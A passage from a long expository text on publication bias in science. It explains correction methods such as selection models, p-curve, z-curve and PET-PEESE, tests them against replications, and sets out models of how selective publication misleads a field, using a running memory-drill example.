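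Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, showed that tests of this kind validly detect selection if studies of different sizes measure the same range of true effects. They added that the corrected estimate can be misleading if read as the true average, for the reason the drill example illustrates. The tests also miss some kinds of selection. If the drill were useless and journals published significant results in both directions, the gains and losses would balance at every study size, and the line would be flat.

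A funnel plot can also be lopsided when no studies are missing. Teachers might supervise the drill more closely in a small study, so the drill really works better there. Researchers who expect a large effect may recruit fewer people because they think they need fewer. P-hacking can also produce the pattern, since a small study's estimate needs more inflation to reach significance.

Trim-and-fill, another method based on the funnel plot, assumes that the missing studies are mirror images of published ones. The analyst removes the most extreme studies on the crowded side, estimates the centre of the rest, then restores the removed studies and adds an invented mirror image of each. But studies go missing because their results were not significant, so they may not mirror the significant ones.

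### Selection models

In a selection model, the analyst estimates how the chance of publication depends on a study's result. Andrews and Kasy describe a population of studies, published and unpublished, whose true effects may differ. Each study produces a z-value, and p(z) is the probability that a study with that z-value is published. This probability reflects the decisions of both authors and journals.

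For a given true effect, the distribution of published results is:

published frequency of z = p(z) × original frequency of z / average of p(z).

Andrews and Kasy give the example of a journal that publishes every significant result and one in ten of the others. If the true effect is zero, 5% of all studies will be significant by chance. The journal publishes all of these and a tenth of the remaining 95%, so about 34% of the published studies will be significant.

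An analyst who knows p(z) can invert the formula to correct a single published estimate. Suppose a drill study of 100 students reports a gain of 4.2 points, a z-value of 2.1. Under this journal's policy, the corrected estimate is about 1.8 points. With a z-value of 4, the correction would be negligible, because a study with a true effect that large would almost always have been significant. Andrews and Kasy advise readers to reduce estimates with z-values around 2 and to accept those above about 4 as reported.

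#### How the data reveal the publication rule

Andrews and Kasy give two ways to estimate p(z). The first uses published studies that other researchers have repeated regardless of how the originals turned out. Suppose researchers run many studies twice, identically. If the first study is significant and the second is not in 40 pairs, we should expect the reverse in about 40 others. If only first studies face selection, and journals publish all the significant ones but only a tenth of the rest, readers will see 40 pairs of the first kind and about four of the second. That ten-to-one ratio is the ratio of the two publication probabilities. The method can also handle replications that are larger than the originals.

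The second approach uses only published studies of different sizes. If study size is unrelated to the true effect, the results of small studies should look like those of large studies with extra noise. The analyst infers the selection from departures from that pattern. The funnel plot relies on the same reasoning, but this approach uses the whole distribution of results and does not need to assume a straight line.

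Neither approach gives the absolute chance of publication. A journal that publishes 100% of significant results and 10% of null ones produces the same pattern of published results as one that publishes 10% and 1%. To calculate how many studies are missing, the analyst must therefore assume what share of the significant ones were published.

#### What Andrews and Kasy found

They applied their method to four literatures. The percentages in the table show how likely a non-significant result was to be published, relative to a significant one.

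| Literature | Data | Estimate using replications | Estimate using published studies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments in economics | 18 studies | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| Psychology, z-value below 1.64 | 73 studies in all | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Psychology, z-value between 1.64 and 1.96 | As above | 20.5% | 30.6% |
| Effect of minimum wages on employment | About 1,000 estimates from 37 studies | None available | 27% to 32% |
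| Effect of deworming on children's weight | 22 estimates from 20 studies | None available | 251%, with a very large margin of error |

In economics, significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones. In psychology, they were over 100 times as likely to be published as results that were not significant even at the 10% level. The two approaches produced similar estimates, which is some reassurance about the second, since it rests on a stronger assumption.

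The ratios of 30 and 100 probably exaggerate the selection by authors and journals. Researchers replicating the economics experiments chose the most important significant finding from each paper, so the estimate combines the chance of being published with the chance of being picked for replication. In the psychology project, teams usually replicated the last result in each article, which may also have been a highlight. The minimum wage data included every estimate in each study, and significant findings that minimum wages reduce employment were about three times as likely to be published as null results. The ratio was similar in the first TESS study.

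Correcting for publication bias reduced the number of confidence intervals that excluded zero from 16 of 18 to 6 in economics and from 62 of 73 to 28 in psychology. It also reduced the estimated average effect of minimum wages from 0.041 to 0.018, which was still statistically significant. Egger's test had found no significant bias in the same minimum-wage data, which suggests that it can miss a fairly strong publication preference.

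In the deworming estimate, by contrast, null results are more likely to be included than significant ones. But with only 22 data points, the estimate is also compatible with no selection, and Andrews and Kasy drew no firm conclusion from it.

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) applied similar corrections to a much larger set of results, 326,060 z-values from the abstracts of medical papers published between 2000 and 2018. They used these to estimate what to expect if a published study were repeated under ideal conditions.

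### P-curve and z-curve

Some methods use only significant results, so they don't need to model the unpublished null ones. P-curve, which Simonsohn and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses the distribution of p-values below 0.05. If there is no effect, a p-value is as likely to be near 0.01 as near 0.04, so about half of the significant p-values will be below 0.025. If there is an effect, smaller p-values are more common. In drill studies with 100 students, about 64% of the p-values from significant, favourable results would be below 0.025 if the true benefit were 2 points, and about 79% if it were 4 points.

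An analyst can therefore estimate the effect from the shape of the curve without knowing how many null results are missing. The method works as long as a result with p = 0.04 is as likely to be published as one with p = 0.001. Van Assen, van Aert and Wicherts (2014) developed a related method, p-uniform, which also tests for publication bias. In their simulations it generally outperformed trim-and-fill.

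Z-curve extends this idea to studies with different levels of power. *How Can I Study from Below, that which Is Above?* (Sotola, 2023) describes it as a way to estimate what percentage of a set of studies would replicate. The analyst converts the significant p-values to z-values and finds the mixture of high-powered and low-powered studies that best reproduces their distribution. The analyst also uses that mixture to estimate the average power of all the studies researchers ran, including those with nonsignificant results.

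If half of a field's hypotheses are true and its studies have 80% power, it should produce about 130 non-significant results for every 96 significant ones. If journals publish all 96 significant results but only four of the non-significant ones, the ratio in Scheel and colleagues' ordinary psychology papers, about 126 non-significant results are missing.

The count depends heavily on small features of the curve. If only a quarter of the hypotheses were true, the share of false positives among the significant results would rise from about 6% to 16%, but the number of non-significant studies would rise from 130 to about 308. The analyst has to detect that modest change in the published results and use it to estimate the number of unpublished studies. Scargle raised a similar concern in 1999 about an earlier attempt to infer the file drawer from the highest z-values, warning that extrapolation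 can multiply small errors.

### How the corrections perform in simulations

In a simulation, the analyst sets the true effect and can check each method against it. *Correcting for Bias in Psychology* (2019), by Carter, Schönbrodt, Gervais and Hilgard, compared ordinary meta-analysis with trim-and-fill, PET, PEESE, PET-PEESE, p-curve, p-uniform and a selection model on simulated literatures. These had different amounts of publication bias, p-hacking and variation in the true effect, with sample sizes typical of psychology.

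Schönbrodt's summary on R-bloggers, *Correcting bias in meta-analyses*, reports that ordinary meta-analysis and trim-and-fill had false positive rates approaching 100% under publication bias. When no studies were missing, ordinary meta-analysis beat all the corrections, even with some p-hacking. Schönbrodt thought analysts could count on having no missing studies only when combining registered reports.

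#### When true effects vary

P-curve and p-uniform overestimate the average when the true effect differs widely between studies. Suppose half of the drill studies use a version that does nothing and the other half use one that adds 4 points, with 100 students in each. The average benefit is 2 points, but about 95% of the significant, favourable results will come from the effective version, so the average true benefit among those studies is about 3.8 points. That figure is correct for the studies that reached significance but too high as an average of all the studies.

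PET-PEESE is also unreliable when true effects vary, especially if they vary with sample size. Data Colada reported that it worked in a simple simulation where every study had the same true effect, sample sizes were spread evenly and there was no publication bias. But Data Colada found that it gave "wholly invalid estimates" in too many realistic situations for its results in psychology to be taken very seriously.

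Selection models allow effects to vary across studies, but the analyst usually has to specify the shape of their distribution, and small meta-analyses contain little information to check it. Z-curve is designed for studies that vary in power, but it does not estimate an effect size.

#### When researchers p-hack

All these methods are less reliable when p-hacking is common. Selection models can account for researchers who run several independent analyses and submit only the significant ones, because that amounts to selective publication. The models fit less well when researchers keep adding participants until a result becomes significant, because the published results no longer follow the distribution the analyst assumed.

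In simulations for Replication Index's *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack found that p-hacking lowered every method's corrected estimates by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. That error is considerable, since many effects in psychology are only two or three times as large. The precision-effect test (PET) overcorrects because p-hacking inflates small studies most. This steepens the regression line through the funnel plot, so the estimated effect at a standard error of zero is too low.

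P-curve underestimates effects when researchers stop collecting data as soon as they reach significance, because their p-values cluster just below 0.05. An analyst using z-curve would infer from the same cluster that power was low and that many studies had gone unpublished. Schimmack helped develop z-curve, so he has an interest in comparisons of the two methods.

The choice of correction method can reverse a conclusion. Researchers have long disputed ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. Replication Index's *Carter et al. (2019)* (2025) reports that PET-PEESE put the average effect at −0.27 standard deviations, which would mean that using self-control improves it, while a selection model put it at 0.33. Inzlicht, Gervais and Berkman had argued in *Bias-correction techniques alone cannot determine the size of the ego depletion effect*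 (2015) that such methods could not settle the question.

### Checking corrections against large replications

Simulations depend on their assumptions, so a more direct check is to compare a meta-analysis with a new study of the same effect, in which many laboratories follow a common plan and commit to reporting whatever they find. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, found 15 such pairs in psychology. The two estimates differed significantly in 12 pairs, and the meta-analyses' estimates were on average almost three times as large as the replications'.

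Kvarven and colleagues also applied three correction methods to the meta-analyses, but none substantially improved the match. This suggests that the corrections do not remove enough bias.

Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, objected that this conclusion assumes that publication bias caused the whole gap. They reanalysed 13 of the meta-analyses under the worst case they could construct, discarding every significant result in the expected direction and averaging only the rest, which publication bias of the usual kind would not have favoured. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations, but in eight of the 13 the estimate was still higher than the replication's.

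Lewis and colleagues suggested that the replications may have measured weaker versions of the effects. Individual researchers often adapt their materials to their own participants, while large replications use the same materials everywhere. One original experiment found that imagining meeting a British Muslim made non-Muslim British students more willing to do so in real life. In the replication, 34 of the 35 sites still used Muslims as the group, although the sites were in nine countries where prejudice against Muslims probably varied. In Lewis's own earlier work on how people learn categories, the original study found an effect of 1.49 and a first replication found 0.17. After she and a colleague removed small differences in method, the effect was 0.71.

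Their worst case may not be severe enough, however, because it assumes that journals and authors treat all non-significant results alike. Andrews and Kasy's estimates for psychology suggest that results just short of significance were about 20 times as likely to be published as weaker ones. If the meta-analyses contain many near misses, the effects in even their non-significant studies will be inflated. Publication bias could then explain more of the gap than Lewis and colleagues calculated, though nobody has shown that it explains all of it.

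Effects with larger meta-analytic estimates still tended to have larger estimates in the replications, with a correlation of 0.72 across the 15 pairs. This is hard to reconcile with Rosenthal's extreme scenario, in which the published studies are all false positives and their results would not predict those of the replications.

### How fields compare

Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses*, re-analysed more than 68,000 meta-analyses from four fields. They fitted selection models, PET-PEESE and models that assumed no bias, and gave more weight to those that predicted the data better. They set the prior probability of an effect at 50% in each meta-analysis.

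| Field | Meta-analyses | Studies in a typical one | Median probability of an effect, uncorrected | Median probability, corrected | Average inflation (standard deviations) | Reported effect divided by corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 67,386 | 5 | 38.0% | 29.7% | 0.13 | 1.62 |
| Environmental sciences | 199 | 26 | 99.8% | 70.7% | 0.33 | 1.78 |
| Psychology | 605 | 18 | 98.9% | 55.7% | 0.13 | 1.39 |
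| Economics | 327 | 66 | 99.9% | 29.7% | 0.15 | 2.16 |

After adjustment for publication bias, the typical meta-analysis in economics went from near certainty that an effect existed to odds of more than two to one against. Part of the fall comes from the number of studies combined. Bartoš and colleagues estimated that bias inflated the evidence by about 15% per study in economics, compared with 27% in psychology and 5% in medicine. Compounded over 66 studies, 15% inflation multiplies the evidence roughly ten-thousandfold. Economics therefore has the most inflation per meta-analysis, even though psychology has more per study.

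The ranking also depends on whether inflation is measured in absolute or proportional terms. Reported effects were inflated by 0.13 standard deviations in both psychology and medicine, but psychology had the smallest proportional inflation because its effects are larger. The environmental sciences had the largest absolute inflation by far. The estimate for medicine is close to the 0.10 that Turner and colleagues measured for the older antidepressants without having to model the missing studies.

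Bartoš and colleagues suggested several reasons for the milder bias in medicine. Trial registration may limit selective reporting, and medical outcomes may be simpler to measure. Their sample also included outcomes such as side effects, for which investigators have little reason to want significant results and may even prefer nonsignificant ones. They cautioned that real differences between studies can produce the same patterns as publication bias.

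Selection may be weak when nobody's success depends on the result. Dalton, Aguinis and colleagues (2012), in *Revisiting the File Drawer Problem in Meta-Analysis*, examined tables of correlations in management and workplace psychology. About 47% of the 37,970 correlations in published papers were not significant, compared with 45% in unpublished manuscripts and 51% in doctoral dissertations. The average correlation was 0.227 in a sample of the published tables and 0.228 in a sample from the dissertations. Dalton and colleagues concluded that the file drawer posed no serious threat to meta-analyses in their field. But researchers usually print such tables in full, including many correlations that have little to do with their main hypothesis. The finding is reassuring for meta-analysts who use those tables, but it does not show that researchers report their main results without selection.

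Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis (2017), as described by New Things Under the Sun, looked for bias in 1,910 meta-analyses from across the sciences by comparing effect sizes with standard errors, as in a funnel plot. They found strong signs of bias in the social sciences and many biological fields, but none in computer science, chemistry, engineering, the geosciences or mathematics. The method works only where researchers estimate effects from noisy data and report the uncertainty. Many machine learning papers do not, so the absence of a pattern in computer science is weak evidence that its researchers publish their failures.

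## What selective publication does to a field's beliefs

Statistical corrections help analysts who suspect that studies are missing, but most readers don't make such corrections, so their beliefs depend on which results were published. A small model can show how much this misleads them.

### What one published result is worth

Suppose many teams test whether the memory drill works. If it is useless, 5% of their studies give a positive result by chance. If it works, 80% do. Every positive result appears in a journal, and each null result appears with probability q. The share of published studies that are positive is then:

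if the drill works: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2q)

if it is useless: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95q)

If q, the share of null results that journals publish, is 10%, then out of 100 studies of a working drill, journals publish 80 positive results and 2 of the 20 nulls, so 98% of the published studies are positive. Out of 100 studies of a useless drill, they publish 5 false positives and on average 9.5 of the 95 nulls, so 34% of the published studies are positive.

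A result is evidence for a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of a positive result if a drill works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. When every study is published, a positive result is 16 times as likely if the drill works, so a reader who began with even odds should be 94% sure that it works after seeing one. When journals publish all the positive results but only a tenth of the null results, 98% of published results are positive if the drill works and 34% if it doesn't. The ratio falls to about 2.8 to 1, and the same reader should be only 74% sure.

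| Chance that a null result is published | Published studies that are positive, if the drill works | If it is useless | Weight of a published positive | Weight of a published null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 5% | 16 to 1 for | 4.75 to 1 against |
| 33% | 92% | 14% | 6.8 to 1 for | 11 to 1 against |
| 10% | 98% | 34% | 2.8 to 1 for | 27 to 1 against |
| 2% | 99.5% | 72% | 1.4 to 1 for | 55 to 1 against |

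The ratio in the second row is close to the one in the first TESS study, and the ratio in the last row is close to Andrews and Kasy's estimates for psychology, which are probably exaggerated. The rarer null results are in journals, the more weight each published one deserves.

The error grows as papers accumulate. Suppose a reader finds four positive studies of the drill and one null. Taken at face value, they favour the drill by about 13,800 to 1. If journals publish only a tenth of the null results, the correct figure is about 2.4 to 1. If journals publish no null results, every published study is positive whether or not the drill works, so the results are not evidence either way. *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, a review of significance testing, calls significant support for a hypothesis "essentially uninterpretable" when the non-significant results on it stay unpublished.

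### Why the number of studies matters

The figure of 2.8 to 1 applies to a reader who sees the first published paper on the drill and doesn't know how many attempts came before it. If the reader knew that only one team had tested the drill, and that the team had found a benefit, the figure would be the full 16 to 1, no matter how many null results journals normally reject.

The difference comes from how many attempts it takes to get a paper published. Under the 10% rule, a study of a working drill has an 82% chance of being published, compared with 14.5% for a study of a useless one. Researchers therefore need about 1.2 attempts on average to publish a first paper on a working drill, and about seven for a useless one. A paper that appears at the first attempt favors a working drill over a useless one by about 5.7 to 1. Multiplying that by the 2.8 for a positive finding gives 16. Readers who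 don't know how many attempts were made can use only the 2.8.

A reader who knows how many studies went unpublished can treat them as evidence. In this model an unpublished study must have had a null result, so each one counts 4.75 to 1 against the drill, as if the reader had seen its data. One published success and two unpublished studies add up to slight evidence against the drill, because 16 divided by 4.75 twice is about 0.7. A registry of studies like the TESS archive can therefore be useful to a careful reader even without results. An unpublished study is weaker evidence if positive results also go unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as a researcher changing jobs. If a fifth of them did, each unpublished study would count only about 2.5 to 1 against the drill.

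The same reasoning explains one of the best-known claims in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005), that a finding is less likely to be true when more teams in its field are seeking statistical significance. If ten teams test the useless drill, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them gets a significant result. If ten teams test a working drill, success is almost certain. At least one significant result is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely if the drill works as if it doesn't, and with twenty teams only about 1.6 times as likely.

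### How selection inflates effects

Selection also distorts the size of the effects that readers see, as when the drill's 2-point benefit appeared in print as 5 points. If journals publish only results with a z-value above 1.96, the inflation follows from the bell curve that describes how estimates scatter around the true effect:

average published z = s + (height of the curve at 1.96 − s) / (share of the curve above 1.96 − s),

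where s is the true effect divided by the standard error. When s is 1, as it is for a 2-point benefit in a study of 100 students, the cutoff lies 0.96 standard errors above the true effect. The curve's height there is 0.252 and the share above it is 0.169, so the average published z-value is 1 + 1.49, or about 2.5 times the true value.

The amount of inflation depends on power, as the drill shows when each study has 100 students and a standard error of 2 points:

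| True benefit | Chance of a significant, favourable result | Average published benefit | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.5% | 4.7 points | Not defined |
| 1 point | 7% | 4.8 points | 4.8 times |
| 2 points | 17% | 5.0 points | 2.5 times |
| 4 points | 52% | 5.5 points | 1.4 times |
| 8 points | 98% | 8.1 points | 1.01 times |

Readers of such a literature would see an average benefit of around 5 points whether the drill did nothing or added 4 points. The cutoff largely determines the published average unless the true effect is big enough for most studies to detect.

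Earlier researchers had demonstrated this pattern, often called the winner's curse, by simulation. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved that the exaggeration always falls as power rises. They also proved that when power is below 50%, the 95% confidence intervals around significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time. In the drill example with a 2-point benefit, the intervals of the published studies contain the true value about 85% of the time. If the drill is useless, the true value is zero and none of the intervals contain it, because a significant result's interval excludes zero by definition.

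At very low power, even the direction of a published effect is unreliable. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) reports Gelman and Carlin's example of a study with 6% power. Its significant results exaggerate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them point the wrong way. Such low power is extreme, but *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that a randomised trial of median power exaggerates the effect by a factor of 2.9 if it reaches significance. By van Zwet and Cator's formula, exaggeration of that size corresponds to a power of about 13%.

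Researchers who believe an inflated estimate will plan studies that are too small. In the practical guide's example, an early trial finds that a drug reduces the rate of an event such as death by 35%, and the investigators calculate that 500 patients will be enough to confirm it. The true reduction is 8%, which would take roughly 27 times as many events to detect. The second trial detects no effect, and people conclude that the first result failed to replicate, even though the first estimate was unrealistic.

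*The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) argues that readers expect too much when they judge from a published effect how likely it is to replicate. Someone who sees the drill's published average of 5 points, with a standard error of 2, would expect an identical study to succeed about 71% of the time. If the true benefit is 2 points, it will succeed 17% of the time. Such disappointments have been common in psychology. *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects* reports that 97% of the 100 original studies in one project had been significant, but only 36% of the replications found a significant effect in the same direction. As with the multi-laboratory replications, selection need not explain the whole gap.

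Requiring stronger evidence from each study would reduce false positives but inflate the published estimates of true effects further. If journals required a p-value below 0.005, the average published estimate for a drill that adds 2 points would rise from 5.0 to 6.4 points, because a study would need a larger chance overestimate to qualify.

Van Zwet and Cator recommend shrinking estimates towards zero by an amount that depends on how large effects in the field usually are. If the true benefits of study techniques vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a study's standard error is also 2 points, the analyst should halve the estimate, so a published 5 points becomes 2.5. Averaged over the field, the halved estimates are unbiased even among significant results alone.

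But the analyst has to know the spread of true effects, and published results are a poor guide to it. Van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million z-values from medical papers and found a large shortage between −2 and 2. To get a fairer sample, they collected 732 z-values from 51 articles, using only the preliminary analyses that researchers ran to decide which variables to study further. Small z-values were the most common in this sample.

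### How false claims become accepted as fact

A false result does little damage if nobody takes it up. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* argues that the most important step comes after publication, when a field accepts a finding as established, as happened with the mistaken claim that stress causes ulcers. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) modelled this step, which they call canonization, in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*.

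In one model, researchers repeatedly test a claim until the community is sure enough to accept or reject it. Journals publish every positive result and a fixed fraction of the null ones. Readers know the tests' error rates and update their beliefs correctly after each paper, except that they do not know that any results are missing. They therefore multiply the odds that the claim is true by 16 for each published positive and divide them by 4.75 for each published null. If journals publish 10% of null results, readers should instead multiply by 2.8 and divide by 27.

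In a model by Nissen and colleagues, true claims almost always become accepted, but whether false claims do depends heavily on how many null results journals publish. Suppose readers begin with even odds and accept a claim once they are 90% sure of it. A single published positive result is then enough, since it makes them 94% sure. According to the model's equations, these readers end up accepting a false claim about 5% of the time if journals publish every null result, and about half the time if journals publish a tenth of them.

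Raising the standard of proof can fail to protect a field from false claims when journals publish few null results. A positive paper multiplies the odds on a claim by 16 and a null paper divides them by 4.75, so the two effects balance when about 36% of published papers are positive. For a false claim, this happens when journals publish about 9% of null results. If they publish more, the average paper lowers belief in the claim, and a field that waits for more evidence will usually reject it. If they publish fewer, the average paper raises belief, and more research makes readers more confident in the false claim. At a publication rate of 5%, a typical paper nearly doubles the odds on the claim.

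The threshold is higher when tests are less reliable. Nissen and colleagues found that, with 60% power, journals had to publish at least about 20% of null results. With 80% power and a false-positive rate of 25%, a stricter standard made false claims more likely to succeed whenever journals published less than about 30% of null results.

The modelers estimated the real publication rate for negative results from the 2008 study of antidepressants, where negative trials were published as negative at little more than a tenth of the rate of positive ones. That rate is close to the threshold. The TESS ratio of about a third is well above it, and at that rate the model's readers would usually reject false claims.

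#### P-hacking in the model

These thresholds assume that the reported false-positive rate is the actual one. Nissen and colleagues also considered tests with a reported rate of 5% and an actual rate of 25%, which p-hacking can easily produce. Readers who trust the reported rate still multiply the odds by 16 for each positive result, so journals would have to publish about 59% of null results, rather than 9%, to keep belief in a false claim from rising. If the actual rate exceeded about 36%, belief would rise even if journals published every null result. The combination of habits that Simmons and colleagues simulated produced a rate of 60.7%.

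In a 2017 blog post about the paper, *the night riders*, the statistician Andrew Gelman suspected that selection within papers matters more than selection between them. He doubted that researchers have many finished papers in their file drawers, and thought they have enough freedom in their analyses to find success in the data they already have. The TESS archive shows that at least one group of researchers had many unpublished null results, but the model supports Gelman's view that publishing them would not be enough. He said he was never sure whether models like this one improve our understanding of how science works or merely confuse it.

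#### When contradicting a claim becomes interesting

Editors may be more willing to publish a null result once everyone believes the claim, because the result is then surprising. Nissen and colleagues therefore modeled a publication rate that rises with belief. In the model, if journals publish 10% of null results on a claim nobody believes, they publish 55% when readers are evenly divided and 91% when readers are 90% sure. Far fewer false claims became accepted under this assumption, but some still did.

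Evolutionary biology may provide an example. The first papers on whether symmetrical animals are more attractive to mates all reported strong associations, but a growing share of later papers found none. Nissen and colleagues thought journals had probably become willing to publish null results once the hypothesis was well established.

#### What the model leaves out

Nissen and colleagues listed several ways in which science may do better than their model:

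- A claim in the model can be supported in only one way. If researchers ask whether two genes' activity is correlated, false positives will appear in both directions, and a meta-analysis should reveal that they cancel out.
- Researchers may lose interest in a claim that keeps producing conflicting results and leave it unresolved.
- A community may need less evidence to drop a claim than to accept it.
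- A false fact eventually conflicts with other facts, which makes a paper that refutes it valuable.

They also warned against using the model to attack well-tested science. It applies to small facts that a field settles after one or two dozen studies, not to the link between smoking and cancer, which rests on far more research and which well-funded opponents had strong reasons to disprove.

### The case for publishing selectively

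Publishing everything could reduce the harm from missing null results, but papers take time to write, review and read. Some researchers have argued that a well-chosen filter could give readers more knowledge for the same number of papers.

*Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* (de Winter and Happee, 2013) simulates researchers repeatedly running the same 50-person study to measure a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Under one policy, journals publish every result. Under the other, they publish the first result only if it differs significantly from zero, and each later result only if it differs significantly from the average of the studies already published, which requires a difference of more than 0.277 standard deviations.

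The early papers under the selective policy were very unreliable, with the first usually too high and the second too low, but the average soon settled near the true effect. When the running average was too high, low results were the most likely to differ significantly from it, so the next paper tended to pull it back down. After 40 publications, the average was typically off by 0.0170, compared with 0.0222 under a policy of publishing everything. Under that policy, it took 68 publications to reduce the error to 0.0170.

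De Winter and Happee argued that the number of publications was the right basis for comparison, because researchers will want to read only so many papers on one question. They compared science to adjusting a shower, where it makes sense to turn the tap further when the water is further from the right temperature.

#### What the selective policy costs

De Winter and Happee reported that it took an average of 704 studies to produce the 40 selective publications. If journals had published all 704, the average would have missed the true effect by only 0.0053. In their reply, *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing*, van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014) stressed that selective publishing takes 17.6 times as much research as publishing everything to fill the same 40 papers.

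At equal accuracy, the selective policy uses 40 papers and about 704 studies, while the other uses 68 of each. The selective policy therefore saves 28 papers but requires about 636 more studies. It uses fewer resources overall only if writing, reviewing and reading one paper takes more resources than running about 23 studies. That is hard to imagine for a clinical trial, though easier for a short online survey or a simulation.

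Van Assen and colleagues also objected that no scientist could see the accuracy de Winter and Happee measured, because it came from comparing 5,000 simulated literatures. A real analyst has one literature and has to estimate the uncertainty from its published results. Under the selective policy, these results disagree so much that the analyst's standard error is 0.051, more than twice the 0.023 under the other policy. The analyst would also conclude that the true effect varies between studies by about as much as its average size, when it is the same in every study. Researchers might then waste years trying to explain why the effect is strong in one place and weak in another.

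This objection is weaker than van Assen and colleagues made it sound. They concluded that selective publishing gives a less precise estimate, but in the original simulation the selective average was closer to the truth for a given number of papers. Their calculation shows that readers could not tell how close it was.

Their second simulation is more damaging to the case for selective publication. They set the true effect to zero and let researchers stop once a meta-analysis could rule out an effect of 0.2 or more. When journals published everything, this took an average of 3.84 studies. Under the selective policy, it took 8.36 publications, which required running about 114 studies.

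#### Does science correct itself?

The selective policy works only if researchers compare each new result with the current consensus and challenge the consensus when the two differ. De Winter and Happee tested what happens if researchers compare each result with zero instead, as most significance tests do. The published average then stayed about 0.10 too high, a third of the true effect, no matter how many papers appeared. If researchers overlooked the three latest publications, the average also took longer to settle and overshot further.

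De Winter and Happee thought that science probably fails to correct itself in this way in many fields, so they did not encourage selective publication. Their doubt has some support in psychology, where papers that failed to replicate were cited as often as those that succeeded, according to *Publishing the most valuable findings* (2022), a research summary from the American Economic Association. Van Assen and colleagues accepted that publishing is expensive and that the selective policy reproduces the swings between extreme early claims and refutations seen in some fields.

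### Publishing for readers who act on the results

The economists Frankel and Kasy (2022) make a more general argument in *Which Findings Should Be Published?*. They assume that a study is valuable because it helps people make better decisions, and that each publication has a downside, such as drawing attention away from other studies. Under these assumptions, journals should publish the results that change people's minds enough to outweigh the downside.

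Suppose schools are deciding how much time to spend on the drill, and expect no benefit, give or take 2 points. A study of 100 students also has a standard error of 2 points, so the schools should move their estimate halfway towards its result. If publication is worthwhile only when it moves that estimate by at least 1 point, the journal should publish any result at least 2 points from zero, in either direction.

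This rule resembles a significance test but leads to different decisions. The journal should publish a gain of 2 points in that study, even though its p-value is 0.32. It should reject a gain of 1 point in a study of 1,600 students, even though its p-value is 0.046, because the schools would hardly change their plans.

Whether a result is surprising depends on what people already believe. If the schools had expected the drill to add 4 points, a finding of no benefit would be worth publishing, but a finding of exactly 4 points would not. Frankel and Kasy use "null result" for a finding that would not change the decision, so they would not call the finding of no benefit null.

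If schools are deciding only whether to adopt the drill, and would not adopt it without new evidence, then only results that would persuade them to adopt it are worth publishing, because an unfavourable result would not change what they do.

#### Why precise null results can still be worth publishing

Frankel and Kasy then added a second stage, in which more evidence arrives and people decide again. In this version, a null result can prevent a later mistake. If a large study has shown that the drill does nothing, schools will be less likely to adopt it when a small study finds a benefit by chance.

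Precise null results are the most valuable. Suppose the schools' next evidence will be a study of 100 students, and publication has the lower cost that Frankel and Kasy use in their illustration. By their formula, a study of about 1,300 students that found no benefit would be worth publishing, but one of 100 students would not. The value disappears if the later evidence will be good enough to settle the question anyway, or too poor for anyone to act on.

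#### The price in credibility

Frankel and Kasy proved that any rule that selects studies for publication by their estimates makes the usual statistics invalid for published studies. The estimates are biased and, under the type of rule Frankel and Kasy recommend, the confidence intervals can miss the truth too often. Readers who find no paper on a question will also be misled unless they adjust for unpublished studies that might exist. If half of all possible drill studies get done and journals publish a tenth of the null results, finding no paper on the drill is evidence against it of about 1.6 to 1. Readers can't make that adjustment if they don't know how many studies to expect.

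Standard statistics stay valid only if journals ignore the findings when deciding what to publish. They can still choose according to precision, and Frankel and Kasy show that they should then favour the more precise studies. Journals that require high power for registered reports already do something similar.

*Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) extends Frankel and Kasy's analysis, which did not model p-hacking in response to the publication rule, to researchers who can manipulate findings, though doing so has drawbacks for them. If journals have a fixed cutoff, many researchers will push their results just over it. Under the best rule in that model, journals set a higher cutoff and sometimes publish results just short of it, so that researchers gain less by manipulating a result to reach it. Journals would still favour surprising results.

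### What the disagreement turns on

The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the burden of publishing. Nissen and colleagues assumed no burden and found no advantage in withholding any result. They cited the decision-theory principle that free information cannot make decisions worse on average, and argued that anyone who finds a benefit in selection must be assuming that publishing papers carries some burden. They accepted that this burden may be real, because a larger literature takes longer to search. Badly documented failures would burden readers still more.

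They were less sympathetic to another model, by McElreath and Smaldino, in which readers judge a claim only by subtracting its published null results from its positive ones. One null and no positives gives a score of −1, and so do four nulls and three positives. With the error rates in the drill example, the single null is evidence of 4.75 to 1 against the claim, while the four nulls and three positives are evidence of about 8 to 1 for it. Readers who use this crude score can benefit from seeing fewer null results, but they would do better to weigh each result by the strength of its evidence.

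Kasy (2021) argues that scientific studies have several legitimate objectives, and that people who want to reform publishing should say which one they have in mind. In Frankel and Kasy's model, journals should favour surprising results if the aim is to improve decisions or to learn the truth, but unsurprising ones if the aim is for each published estimate to be as close to the truth as possible. Surprising estimates may also come from flawed studies, which would make an extreme result less persuasive than its standard error suggests.

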